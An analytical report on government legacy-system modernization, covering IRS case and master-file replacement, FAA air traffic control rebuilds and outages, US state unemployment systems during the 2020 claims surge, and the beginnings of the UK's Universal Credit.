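The IRS may keep running an old system after building its replacement. It plans to move 34 case management systems into a new one, but by late 2025 it had not retired any of them, and in fiscal year 2024 it spent over $39 million running 20 of them. In April 2025 it also began defining legacy systems by how well they serve the agency's mission instead of by age, programming language or supplier support, so a system could leave the official count without any change to its code.

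### The paper-scanning project

Scanning tax returns requires no knowledge of assembly code, and the IRS has a strong reason to do it. Only 6 percent of individual returns were filed on paper in the 2025 filing season, but they accounted for 72 percent of the cost of processing all individual returns, according to *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing*, a TIGTA bulletin.

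In 2021 the agency began planning scanning pilots. It aimed to process all returns without paper by the 2025 filing season, but *IRS Misses Its Goal For Paperless Processing, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that it missed that goal. By 6 December 2025, its four contractors had scanned 4 percent of 10.7 million paper returns.

FedScoop's *National Taxpayer Advocate pins some IRS modernization blame on procurement hurdles* describes one cause. The IRS did not have full contracts in place by the 2025 season, so it awarded a temporary contract without full competition, and rival suppliers challenged the award in court. The agency estimated that a delay in scanning would cost at least $173,000 a day.

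The new process also brought security problems. FedScoop's *Watchdog flags security issues with IRS's Zero Paper Initiative* reports that TIGTA inspected two contractor sites and found 14 employees who had access to taxpayer information without IRS authorization. One site had failed to fix 48 percent of its vulnerabilities on time.

### Technical difficulty or interruption

Technical difficulty best explains the end of CADE in 2009, the long code conversion and most of the postponement in 2024. If money and stable leadership had been enough, the work should have gone fastest between August 2022 and the end of 2024, when the agency had its largest budget for modernization. It spent about $2.1 billion of the new money on 37 programmes and projects in fiscal year 2024 alone. It got the new engine running beside the old one, but still needed another season of tests.

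Officials attributed the 2022 suspension to moving staff to other priorities. It began before Congress cut the new funding, so those cuts cannot explain it. The agency's leaders also chose to pause work in early 2025, yet the engine still went into production that summer, perhaps because most of the work was already done. If the cuts have delayed the replacement, the delay is more likely to appear in the later parts, which now have no published finish date.

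The scanning project had no old code to convert and was already late before the cuts of 2025, so procurement better explains its first delays.

Interruptions are more harmful for the master file because the work is technically difficult. The investment plan notes that new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old programming languages, and that many of those who know them are eligible to retire. In 2025 the government offered employees early retirement. An agency can restore a budget in a year, but it may take much longer to replace someone who knows why a 40-year-old instruction is in the code. The same people may also have to program each new tax law, including the large one that Congress passed in July 2025.

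### Security work at the same agency

The IRS has made faster progress on some kinds of hardening than on replacing the file. By March 2026, 314 of 336 systems met the rules for phishing-resistant sign-in. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026* also reports that 16 systems with sensitive data failed to send their activity logs to the central monitoring tool, down from 53 about a year earlier.

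The IRS was also doing badly at other basic tasks. Six of the seven systems TIGTA sampled had critical vulnerabilities left unfixed past the 30-day limit, and the IRS could not produce an inventory of its critical software. Its chief information officer disputed some of TIGTA's ratings, though not necessarily these findings.

Staff cuts create security work too, because someone has to remove each departing employee's access. Before the cuts, TIGTA had found 279 people who had left the agency but still had access to at least one sensitive system, although the risk was lower because they had lost their network access. In 2025 the agency had to remove access for more than 25,000 people.

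Purchasing delays have also slowed hardening. The IRS planned to finish encrypting its stored data in fiscal year 2024, but the target is now fiscal year 2027.

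## US air traffic control

Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controllers manage up to 45,000 flights a day, around the clock and with no quiet season. The IRS, by contrast, posts its transactions overnight and could test a new tax engine for a whole filing season before using it. The IRS can also correct a wrong refund later, while a controller who loses radar or radio may have only minutes to keep two aircraft apart.

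Rebuilding the system also means replacing physical equipment. Controllers work in airport towers, approach facilities that handle traffic near airports, and 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. Their software depends on radars, radio sites and long-distance lines, some of which are copper wires from the 1960s. To replace one radio, the FAA may have to send a technician to a remote site and keep the old radio working until the new one is reliable. Michael McCormick, a former vice president in the FAA's air traffic arm, warns in Scripps News' *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* that new technology can overwhelm the old equipment around it.

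### The Advanced Automation System

*US lacks funding to complete first phase of air traffic control reforms* (Shepardson, 2026) dates the FAA's first comprehensive modernization plan to 1982. The plan's main project was the Advanced Automation System, new workstations and computers to process radar and flight data for controllers. In 1983 the FAA expected to spend $2.5 billion and finish in 1996. GAO reports that the FAA held a four-year design competition and gave IBM the development contract in 1988. Five of the 13 planned years had therefore passed before development began.

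By September 1992 the cost estimate had doubled and the finish date had slipped six years. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1992) blames the FAA for underestimating the work and reports that controllers were still using 20-year-old equipment. In March 1994 the FAA raised its estimate to $6.9 billion and put the chance of finishing by 1998 at 50 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Traffic System Update Costs Escalate*. The newspaper reported a delay of at least 20 months, presumably counted from a later schedule than the original one from 1983. GAO found that by the end of 1994 the project was eight years behind the original schedule and its estimated cost had reached $7.6 billion.

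In June 1994 the FAA broke the project up into three smaller ones, at an estimated $6 billion, and accepted that they would do less. According to GAO's *Advanced Automation System*, GAO had advised the FAA not to accept the part for the en route centres until it met every critical requirement. The FAA instead scaled that part back and renamed it the Display System Replacement. Its software was still unstable in March 1995. The FAA left the computers behind the displays to a later project, En Route Automation Modernization.

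The problem continued with smaller projects. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2005) examined 16 major FAA purchases and found that 13 missed their original targets for cost, schedule or performance. The largest cost increase was about $1.5 billion.

### NextGen

In 2003 the government launched the Next Generation Air Transportation System, or NextGen, to introduce satellite surveillance and digital messages between pilots and controllers. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, puts the estimated cost at $36 billion, while Reuters' *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling* (2025) gives $15 billion, probably because the two figures count different things. The Transportation Department's inspector general issued 50 reports on NextGen and related programmes and made more than 200 recommendations.

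By the end of 2024 the FAA had achieved about 16 percent of the benefits it expected from NextGen. AVweb's *What Happened?* lists poor planning, outdated cost estimates, staff shortages and repeated delays among the causes. In a 2023 review, GAO found that the FAA had beaten its target for digital communication at control towers but had missed a target for bringing initial services to 20 other facilities.

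The 16 percent is a share of NextGen's benefits, not of its equipment. *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Representative Troy Nehls said at a congressional hearing in December 2026 that less than 20 percent of NextGen "was actually deployed". If he was using the same figure, he overstated the failure, because an agency can install most of a system and still get little benefit from it, for example if airlines have not fitted their aircraft with compatible equipment.

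One failure from the NextGen years is directly relevant to the current rebuild. In 2012 the FAA gave Harris Corporation, now part of L3Harris, a $291 million contract to update the equipment that carries controllers' voices. The FAA ended the project in 2018 after spending $160 million, according to CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions*.

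### The 2024 audit

In 2023 the FAA rated how well it could keep each of its 138 air traffic control systems running, on a scale from A to E where A meant serious shortages of spare parts and money. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) reports that 51 systems were unsustainable and 54 were potentially unsustainable. Of these 105 systems, 58 were critical to the safety and efficiency of air traffic.

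The FAA had projects under way to modernize 90 of the 105 systems. GAO identified 17 systems as especially worrying. Ten of these were due to be modernized in 2030 or 2031 and three in 2034 or 2035, while four had no modernization project. Three of the 17 were less than ten years old, including a two-year-old system with the worst rating. So an agency can lack parts and money even for a recently built system. The ratings do not measure how easily an attacker could get into a system.

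Much of the time passed before the FAA had settled its plans. A major project needs a baseline, which is an approved set of targets for cost, schedule and performance. GAO found that the FAA took an average of four years and seven months to set baselines for 11 projects that required them. Two other projects still had no baseline more than six years after they began.

### The pilot-notice system

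An outage on 11 January 2023 prompted these ratings. The system that sends pilots notices about closed runways, restricted airspace and other temporary conditions went down, and the FAA stopped departures across the country. *FAA Modernization Faces Cost and Schedule Risks* (2026), a post on the policy blog View from Arch Street that draws on GAO's work, reports nearly 10,000 delayed flights and more than 1,300 cancellations.

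The FAA concluded that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Many people had feared a cyberattack. AVweb's *FAA Completes First Phase Of NOTAM System Overhaul* gives the cause as a corrupted database file. (NOTAM is the usual abbreviation for these notices.) Both accounts can be true, since the deletion may have damaged the database.

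The FAA first repaired its old NOTAM system, adding safeguards to the database and maintenance procedures. Replacing the system took longer, and in 2025 the FAA set a new timetable, with the software due in July and in operation by September, according to FLYING's *FAA Races to Modernize NOTAM System, Targets 2025 Rollout*. The FAA chose CGI Federal through a simplified competition among suppliers, and the company built a cloud-hosted service.

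The first users received notices from the new service on 29 September 2025, on schedule, and the FAA then ran it alongside the old one. The Department of Transportation expected it to replace the main old system, the US NOTAM System, in February 2026, but the switch was delayed until April. NBAA (2026), which represents business aviation, told its members to expect the switch between midnight and 4 a.m. on 18 April. That month, the FAA moved thousands of users to the new service and shut down the old system.

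In May, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA had finished this phase "years ahead of schedule", but that depends on which schedule is used. MeriTalk's *FAA Claims Victory in First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul* (2026) reports that the previous administration expected to complete the work in late 2027. However, that date was for the whole job, and the FAA still had to retire a second old platform, the Federal NOTAM Service, later in 2026. An earlier plan, described in CAPA's *US FAA implements phase one of NOTAM system overhaul*, called for retiring the old system by mid-2025 and finishing the second phase in 2030. Under that plan, the April shutdown was most of a year late, but the second phase could finish about four years early.

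Even so, this was fast for the FAA. It shut down the main old system three years and three months after the failure, and less than seven months after the new one came into use. Some of the speed probably came from the type of system. The service distributes text and data, so the FAA did not have to install radars or rebuild towers, and it could run the old and new versions side by side without asking controllers to work two sets of equipment. The simplified purchase also helped.

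### The rebuild announced in 2025

In May 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, which replaced NextGen. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), the first phase covers communications, surveillance, weather and training systems, and is due in December 2028. The second phase will replace the automation software that tracks aircraft and manages traffic. The FAA expects this phase to cost about $10.2 billion, excluding buildings, but has not set a start or completion date.

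Duffy has promised more than that plan contains. In April 2026 he said the whole project was mostly on track to finish before President Trump leaves office, though a few parts were a little behind, Government Executive (2026) reports. In September he said the core infrastructure and software could be ready by the end of 2028 if Congress paid for it.

The first phase is scheduled to take three years and seven months from announcement to completion. That is a year less than the FAA had needed, on average, just to set a baseline.

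Congress provided $12.5 billion in July 2025, of which $9 billion was for systems and $3.5 billion for buildings. GAO reported in September 2026 that the first phase's systems would cost $10.6 billion and that the FAA was still $574 million short. The cost of the telecommunications part alone had risen from $4.75 billion to $5.91 billion. The next day the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the phase would cost $16 billion, according to AVweb's *Bedford*. The $3.5 billion for buildings explains only part of the $5.4 billion difference.

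Requests for further money have grown faster. FedScoop's *FAA asks Congress for $30B to finish air traffic control modernization* (2026) reports that the department asked for another $30 billion in September 2026. By December it wanted $50.1 billion. These requests include airport buildings and runways, so they do not show how much the price of the same equipment has risen.

In December 2025 the FAA gave Peraton, a technology contractor, $1.5 billion to oversee the rebuild. Eight months later, officials were reportedly considering a smaller role for the company (Ryan 2026, *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*). L3Harris runs the telecommunications network under a contract that dates from 2002.

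The table shows how far parts of the rebuild had progressed, using figures from GAO, FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* and CAPA's *US FAA delays completion of RSR installations to Sep-2028* (2026).

| Part of the rebuild | Delivered | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Copper lines replaced with fibre | 2,560 by May 2026 | 5,170 |
| Upgraded network routers | 400 installed and 69 working by late 2026 | More than 3,600 |
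| Radars | First one in service by September 2026 | Up to 612, by September 2028 instead of June |
| Automation platform | Behind schedule in December 2026 | No completion date |

The cable work has gone well. L3Harris said in mid-November 2026 that it had converted more than 70 percent of the lines. If the May and November figures count the same lines, it has converted about 4 percent of the total each month since May and at that rate would finish in mid-2027. But only about 2 percent of the planned routers were working. The FAA had converted more than 400 radio sites, installed 101 systems that show controllers what is moving on the airport surface, and given 25 towers electronic displays in place of paper strips.

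The FAA has brought in some new software quickly. In June 2026 it awarded Air Space Intelligence, a software company, a contract worth nearly $876 million for tools to manage traffic flow. By September it was using one of the tools around Washington, D.C., to recommend routes and schedules with AI. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that 23 House Democrats asked GAO in October to audit the tools. They said controllers had little say in the design and received little training. The FAA can start using such a tool in one region because it helps manage traffic flow without replacing the old tracking systems.

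GAO mainly criticized the FAA's planning. The first phase consists of 11,389 projects, each with its own schedule, and the FAA had no master schedule linking them. As a result, two crews could be installing different equipment at the same tower in the same period. The FAA also had no reliable estimate of what the new systems would cost to run. GAO concluded that the FAA was "buying delivery speed at the risk of cost uncertainty and potential disruptions". The FAA replied that it was largely on plan, with over 95 percent of specific tasks on track. It said it had too many projects to coordinate in one schedule and was testing an AI tool to help.

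### The ground stop of November 2026

Two months after GAO's warning, an upgrade halted departures nationwide. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre line he was connecting to had a fault. According to Bedford, the installation set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line.

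The flood destabilised 17 of the 22 en route centres. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures around 3:30 p.m. Some radios and radar feeds kept working, and controllers brought the aircraft down safely. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Reuters' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, many times the number in 2023.

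Duffy argued that the failure showed the need to replace old equipment sooner. GAO seems to have been right to warn about disruption, but a master schedule might not have prevented this failure, because only one crew was involved. Testing the fibre line before connecting it might have prevented it. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two kinds of router, which the FAA would have had to deal with however fast it replaced its equipment. The findings are still preliminary, and Duffy has asked for an independent investigation.

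The FAA found no evidence of a cyberattack, but the failure exposed a weakness that an attacker could perhaps use. Work on one router at a remote site had disrupted most of the country's en route centres. L3Harris blocked traffic from two suspect sites, and technicians turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. These changes took days at most. The FAA also suspended further router installations, according to *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) from Travel Noire, a travel site that draws on news agencies. The suspension made the old network safer but slowed its replacement.

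### What the deadline can test

If the FAA finishes the first phase in December 2028, it will have replaced equipment at thousands of sites in less time than it used to spend setting baselines for some projects. That would be strong evidence that a slow agency can speed up when it gets money in advance and a minister keeps pressing for results. It would be weaker evidence about core software, because the Advanced Automation System failed at replacing controllers' computers and displays, and most of the comparable work is now in the second phase, which has no deadline.

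The FAA could also meet the date by reducing the scope of the work, as it did when it cut back the Advanced Automation System in 1994, so a fair test would hold it to the scope planned in May 2026. GAO considers the tower voice switches the riskiest part of the phase, because the FAA has to run old and new switches at the same time and its last attempt to replace voice equipment failed.

A short delay would mean little. The FAA plans to modernize its voice radios nine years earlier than it once intended, so a three-year delay would still leave them six years ahead of the old plan. A delay of many years would make the rebuild resemble the earlier programmes. The cause of a delay would also matter. By December 2026 the FAA had committed only about $4.5 billion of its $12.5 billion, so a shortage of money would not yet explain delays in the first phase. It could explain delays in the second,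 for which Bedford says he urgently needs funds.

Bedford has also said that the FAA is behind schedule in building the secure digital network that will replace the one that failed in November. Until the replacement is ready, the new fibre lines connect to the old network, so the FAA could finish most of the cable work on time and still have to defend the old network.

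## US state unemployment systems in 2020 and after

The IRS and the FAA each run one national system, so nobody can see how either would have performed with different software. Unemployment insurance allows a comparison because fifty-three agencies do much the same job under one federal law, some on old computer systems and some on new ones. In spring 2020, these agencies received a record number of claims within a few weeks.

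### One programme, 53 agencies

Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of the wages of workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Each state runs its own version, as do the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Federal law sets the outline and the Department of Labor oversees the agencies, but each state decides how much it pays, for how long and to whom. Before the pandemic, Florida paid at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, while New Jersey paid up to $713 a week for 26 weeks. Because the rules differ, software written for one state needs changes before another can use it.

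A state unemployment agency has a benefit system that records claims, helps decide who is eligible and calculates payments. It also has a tax system that collects contributions and wage reports from employers, and a way of handling appeals. Some states run all three as one system, while others have separate systems of very different ages.

Federal grants help states pay to administer unemployment insurance. According to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), this funding fell from about $3.2 billion in fiscal year 2010 to about $2.5 billion in 2019, a drop of 21 percent, or 32 percent after inflation. The Labor Department divides the money partly by the number of claims, so an agency gets least when unemployment is low, which is also when its staff have the most time to rebuild a system. Funding rises again when claims do, but by then the staff are busy paying those claims.

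### What failed in spring 2020

Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, a draft by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, gives the highest weekly number of new claims before the pandemic as 695,000. In late March and early April 2020 the number passed 6 million a week, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), or almost nine times the old record. (Britain's benefit system faced a surge in the same weeks, which the next section covers.)

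The agencies also had to carry out a new law. On 27 March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which created three temporary programmes:

- a supplement of $600 a week for everyone on unemployment benefit, until the end of July;
- up to 13 extra weeks of benefit for people who had used up their normal entitlement;
- benefits for people whom the normal programme leaves out, such as the self-employed.

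The age of the state systems influenced the law. An adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that lawmakers wanted to replace a larger share of each person's wages, but that reprogramming the state systems to do so would have taken too long. They chose a flat $600 instead, and the typical claimant received more than their old job had paid.

The surge in claims overloaded computer systems, call centres and the staff who reviewed claims. In Nevada, officials counted about 350,000 claims a week at the start, and the benefit and tax systems crashed. In Arkansas, callers waited two hours on average until the state moved its call centre to an outside cloud service. The wait then fell to 17 minutes when the centre had enough staff. Wisconsin's system rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and an employee had to review each rejected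 claim. The state expanded the unit that did these reviews from 16 people to 140. In June, it was still working through claims from March.

Nationally, the share of first payments that arrived within 21 days fell from about 97 percent in March 2020 to about 52 percent in June. The Labor Department considers 87 percent acceptable. The delays lasted much longer than the first surge of claims, and the share was back at about 52 percent in October 2021.

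Few states had load-tested their systems, which means sending them many simulated claims at once to find out which part fails first. An agency can do this without replacing any of its system.

In several states, the oldest part of the system held up best. Officials in Delaware, Pennsylvania and Texas told GAO that their mainframes handled the volume. Delaware had to add capacity to its web pages and telephones, and Texas had trouble with its public web applications. Hicks likewise found that the errors in New Jersey came from the claims website. Delaware and Texas were both arguing at the time that they needed new machines, which makes it less likely that their officials were overstating how well the old ones performed.

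### Adding new rules to old systems

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) audited how states carried out the new law and measured the time from the law's passage to each state's first payment. States took an average of 25 days to pay the weekly supplement, 38 days to pay the self-employed and 50 days to pay the extra weeks. Individual states' times ranged from 3 to 111 days.

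States with legacy systems started the extra weeks of unemployment benefits 15 days later than states with modernized systems, and started the programme for the self-employed 8 days later. Officials in 17 of 50 states and territories said their systems could not carry out parts of the federal law that created these benefits.

Arkansas may show why the two gaps differ. It had a contractor build a new system for the self-employed but added the extra weeks to its existing one. If other states did the same, old code would have delayed the extra weeks more than payments to the self-employed, because programmers had to change it. Either way, 15 days is a small part of a 108-day range. Staff shortages also contributed to the delays, and state officials complained that the Labor Department's guidance was late and unclear.

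### Navarrete's comparison of the states

Navarrete asks whether old benefit systems reduced people's spending. Every state once ran its benefit system in COBOL. By 2020, 22 of the 50 states had moved off it. Navarrete classified the states mainly from news articles, emails to state officials and the records of the National Association of State Workforce Agencies.

The outcome is daily spending on credit and debit cards in each state from February to December 2020, relative to January and adjusted for the season. The data cover about a tenth of US card spending. In simplified form, the model is:

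spending = state effect + day effect + β × (COBOL state after 13 March) + controls + error

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the day effect removes anything that affected the whole country on a given day. β measures how much further spending fell in COBOL states than in other states from 13 March, when the government declared an emergency. The table shows how the estimate changes as Navarrete adds controls.

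| Controls added, in order | Extra fall in card spending in COBOL states (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| Republican share of the 2016 vote | 2.8 |
| Covid-19 cases and deaths | 2.8 |
| Five state characteristics, including poverty and education | 2.6 |
| Unemployment rate | 2.4 |

Navarrete prefers the 2.8-point estimate. The weekly results show a gap in every week after the declaration. It was widest after 11 weeks, at 4.4 points, and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year.

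Late payments are probably how old software reduced spending, so Navarrete also compares the share of claimants who waited more than 70 days for a first payment. That share rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states. With all the controls, the estimate rises to 4.0 points, so it is less stable than the one for spending. It may also be too low, because the wait is measured from the date of filing, and people in COBOL states probably had more trouble filing.

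But long waits were common everywhere. From June to December 2020, an average of 18.7 percent of first payments took more than 70 days, up from less than 1 percent before the pandemic. A difference of two to four points is small by comparison. Before 2020, COBOL states had slightly fewer long delays than the others, so the old systems seem to have become a handicap only when claims surged and the rules changed.

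### How much weight the $40 billion can bear

Navarrete estimates that the old systems reduced economic output by at least $40 billion between April and July 2020. To get this figure, Navarrete takes yearly consumer spending in the 28 COBOL states, excludes categories rarely paid for by card, such as housing and health care, and multiplies the rest by 2.8 percent and by 121/365, the share of the year covered. The $40 billion figure implies that the included spending was about $4.3 trillion a year.

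The estimate leaves out housing, health care and the rest of 2020, which tends to make it too low. It also treats every dollar of lost spending as a dollar of lost output, which tends to make it too high, since some of the money would have been spent on imports. The standard error on the 2.8 points is 1.3, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly $4 billion to $76 billion even if the method is right.

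The main problem with the method is that COBOL states leaned more Democratic, and people there were more careful about the virus and spent more time at home. They would have spent less in restaurants whatever software their state used. Controlling for the 2016 vote removed about a third of the original gap, but vote share is only a rough measure of caution, so some of the remaining 2.8 points may also be due to caution.

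The pattern of spending partly supports Navarrete's explanation. The gap was largest, at 3.4 points, for nondurable goods such as food and clothing, which people would cut back on if their benefits were late. It was small and statistically insignificant for the richest quarter of consumers, who were least likely to lose their jobs. But the poorest quarter showed no clear gap either. Navarrete suggests that the data for that group are noisy, or that people who needed the money for rent kept trying until their claims went through.

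In another check, Navarrete assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random, 1,000 times, and compared the real gap with the gaps this produced. The real gap was significant at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the 5 percent level the main estimate meets. The 70-day results may look more certain than they are, because their standard errors are clustered by month although the software differs by state.

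Even if the gap is real, COBOL may not be the cause. States that still used it in 2020 were also more likely to have websites that did not work on phones, or processes that needed a clerk at every step. Navarrete accepts this and treats COBOL as a sign of an old system. The study is therefore consistent with neglect having done more harm than COBOL.

Replacing the systems would probably have cost much less than $40 billion. Navarrete estimates a cost of under $500 million for all 28 states, based on one Wisconsin contract worth $16.5 million. That estimate looks too low, because the two complete projects in GAO's sample cost $32 million and $90 million. At those prices, replacing the systems in 28 states would have cost $0.9 billion to $2.5 billion. Comparing these costs with the $40 billion assumes that the new systems would have worked.

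### New systems that failed

Florida had modernized its system before the pandemic, but it still failed. Nevada's benefit, tax and appeals systems, installed between 2010 and 2015, crashed in the first weeks. Tennessee's benefit system, which dated from 2016, also crashed. Navarrete's 22 states without COBOL include at least Florida, so the 2.8-point difference is between states with old systems and a group that includes a newer system that failed.

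Nevada's main problem was poor software. The supplier had originally developed the tax system for banks and no longer supported it, and the state had a backlog of more than 1,950 defects. In 2021, six years after finishing its new system, Nevada decided to replace all of it. Tennessee began replacing its new benefit system the same year, after five years of use. Building such a system can take a state about as long as these two lasted.

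Maine's new system, finished in 2018, stayed stable when claims rose from an average of 2,400 in the preceding months to almost 80,000 in the first month of the pandemic. Payments were still late at first, because Maine had too few trained staff and had to write code for the new programmes. Two of the eight states that GAO studied said modernization had let them start those programmes quickly.

A new system can also delay payments without a surge in claims. In Massachusetts, the share of claimants paid within 35 days fell from about three-quarters to 42 percent after a new system went live in May 2025. That is a fall of more than 30 percentage points, while Navarrete estimates that COBOL increased late payments by three to four points at about the same threshold, five weeks. The two figures may not count the same claims, and other causes may have contributed to the fall in Massachusetts.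 But the difference is so large that a state with a working old system has good reason to time its replacement carefully.

### Pandemic fraud as a race

Criminals could steal from any of these systems without breaking in, by filing a claim in someone else's name through the public website. The programme for the self-employed was especially exposed, because states normally check claims against wage reports from employers, and a self-employed person has no employer to file one.

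In its report *CARES Act*, published on 21 April 2020, 25 days after the law of that name passed, the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General advised the department and the states to set up strong controls. On average, states first paid self-employed workers in early May. That month, the department told states which checks they had to run on the new programmes. By mid-May, about seven weeks after the law passed, the US Secret Service was warning that an organised ring was using stolen identities to file claims in several states.

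The states were slower. The inspector general found that 20 of 50 states had not run every required check by the end of July 2020, when states had drawn $284 billion for the three programmes. The required checks also suited an older kind of fraud, and none was mainly a test of identity. Two compared claims with employers' records to find people who had gone back to work, and the third looked at immigration status.

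Old technology was part of the problem, since some officials said their systems could not compare so many claims with other records. But the government had also chosen to put speed first, and on 10 April the White House budget office told agencies to get money out quickly. If a state had held back payments to check identities, honest claimants would have gone without income. Delaying money that people need for food and rent does more harm than a bank or shop often does by refusing a doubtful transaction.

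Estimates of the loss measure different things:

- The inspector general calculated that $39.2 billion was at risk by January 2021, simply by assuming that 10 percent of the $392 billion in federal funding for the three programmes went on improper payments.
- The Labor Department's estimate of improper payments rose from $8.0 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $78.1 billion in 2021. This includes honest mistakes, and at the time it left out the programme for the self-employed.
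- In September 2023 GAO estimated fraud alone at between $100 billion and $135 billion.

The last estimate is the most useful here because it covers fraud across all the pandemic programmes. It equals about 11 to 15 percent of the $878 billion that states paid between April 2020 and September 2022. By January 2022, at least 146 people had pleaded guilty to federal charges, and charges were pending against at least 249 more.

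States later added identity checks without waiting for new core systems. By February 2023 all eight states in GAO's sample had hired contractors to verify identities, but only two had finished modernizing, one of them before the pandemic. NASWA also runs a shared service that lets states check claims against one another's data for fraud. Hardening was much faster than replacement, but it was still too slow, because most of the pandemic money went out in the first year and a half and the temporary programmes ended in September 2021.

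### How long the projects took

GAO chose its eight states to vary in size, region and progress, so they are not a representative sample. The durations below are based only on start and end years, so each could be off by almost a year.

| State | What the project covers | Start | End | Years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Benefits, appeals and tax | 2012 | 2018 | 6 | $90 million |
| Pennsylvania | Benefits and appeals | 2015 | 2021 | 6 | $32 million |
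| Texas | Benefits, appeals and tax | 2018 | 2024 (planned) | 6 | $76 million (estimate) |
| Delaware | Benefits, appeals and tax | 2022 | 2026 (planned) | 4 | $49 million to $85 million (estimate) |
| Nevada | Benefits, appeals and tax | 2021 | 2025 (planned) | 4 | $72 million (estimate) |
| Tennessee | Benefits, appeals and tax | 2021 | 2025 (planned) | 4 | $32 million for benefits and appeals (estimate) |
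| Arkansas | Benefits and tax | 2023 | 2025 (planned) | 2 | $35 million (estimate) |
| Ohio | Benefits, appeals and tax | 2018 | No date | Unknown | $36 million for the tax part |

Both finished projects took six years. The five unfinished projects with an end date had a median planned duration of four years. Two finished projects are too few to show how long such work normally takes, but a schedule shorter than earlier projects needed is a common sign of trouble.

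Much of the time passed before anyone wrote code. Texas decided to modernize in 2018 and signed its main contract in January 2021. Nevada asked for bids in February 2022 and announced a winner that December. In Arkansas, losing bidders protested and the state could not afford an outside supplier, so it decided to do most of the work itself.

Ohio finished its unemployment tax system in about three years. The same project was supposed to deliver the benefit and appeals systems, but the state ended the contract in January 2023 after a federal grand jury in West Virginia indicted two former employees of the contractor, accusing them of stealing source code. Five years after the project began, Ohio was planning the benefit system from scratch.

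Measuring from a project's start date can also leave out an earlier failed attempt. Texas began improving its benefit system and replacing its tax system in 2012, then cancelled both projects. Even if the later project had finished on time in 2024, the work would have taken 12 years from the first attempt.

### States that tried to share a system

Since the agencies do similar work, they could in principle build one system and share the cost. Between 2009 and 2017 the Labor Department gave grants to groups of states, called consortia, that agreed to try this. An appendix to GAO's 2023 review covers seven of their projects.

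Arizona, Wyoming, Idaho and North Dakota formed one group in 2009. Idaho left in 2011 and Colorado joined as leader. In 2015 the group stopped its contractor's work after paying $16.7 million without getting a system it could accept, and North Dakota left. Arizona and Colorado withdrew the next year. Wyoming finished a system alone in May 2019, ten years after the group formed.

Vermont, Maryland and West Virginia formed a group in 2011 to rebuild their unemployment systems, but ran into staff shortages and poor work from their contractor. Vermont and West Virginia dropped out. Maryland continued and launched its system in September 2020, about nine years after the group formed and several months too late for the first surge of pandemic claims.

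New York and New Jersey got $8 million in 2013 to work out what a joint unemployment system should do. They estimated that building it would cost $70 million to $80 million, could not find the money, and had ended their partnership by 2017.

The most successful group of states adopted a system that one member had already begun. Maine used Mississippi's existing contract and adapted the product to its own laws. Rhode Island was also a founding member, and Connecticut joined later and launched its version in July 2022. Maine still needed six years, and its officials said that states used to deciding alone had found it hard to agree on shared changes. North and South Carolina now use a common benefit system, though Georgia left their group in December 2019.

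Sharing code also means that one repair can protect every member, at the risk that a flaw in that code exposes them all.

### How many states still use old systems

By Navarrete's count, 28 of 50 states (56 percent) had COBOL in their benefit systems in 2020. In June 2023, NASWA counted 34 of the 53 states and territories (64 percent) with a legacy system for benefits, taxes or both. The two figures do not show a trend, because NASWA counted legacy systems in any programming language and included tax systems. Tennessee, for example, had a seven-year-old benefit system in 2023 but a tax system about 40 years old.

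NASWA's figure is more than three years old, and the current one is probably lower. Four of the six unfinished projects in GAO's sample were due by the end of 2025, though some may have run late. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to improve the state programmes, including their technology and fraud defences, but took back half in June 2023. Navarrete notes that the grants available for modernizing technology fell from $600 million to $200 million.

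## Universal Credit in the United Kingdom

Britain also had a surge in benefit claims in March 2020, but the new claims went to a single national system, Universal Credit. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had announced the system almost ten years earlier and had abandoned its first version. It had offered the second version in every Jobcentre (local DWP office) for little more than a year.

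### What it replaced

Universal Credit is a monthly payment to people of working age who are out of work or on a low income. It replaced six benefits: Income Support, income-based Jobseeker's Allowance, income-related Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), Housing Benefit, Child Tax Credit and Working Tax Credit. DWP paid the first three, local councils administered Housing Benefit, and the tax authority, HMRC, paid the tax credits.

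*From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026), a history written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, draws partly on interviews with people who ran the programme. DWP's guidance on its benefit rules ran to 8,000 pages. An adviser might have to consult several computer systems to tell a claimant whether taking a job would leave them better off, and in complicated cases this took 45 minutes.

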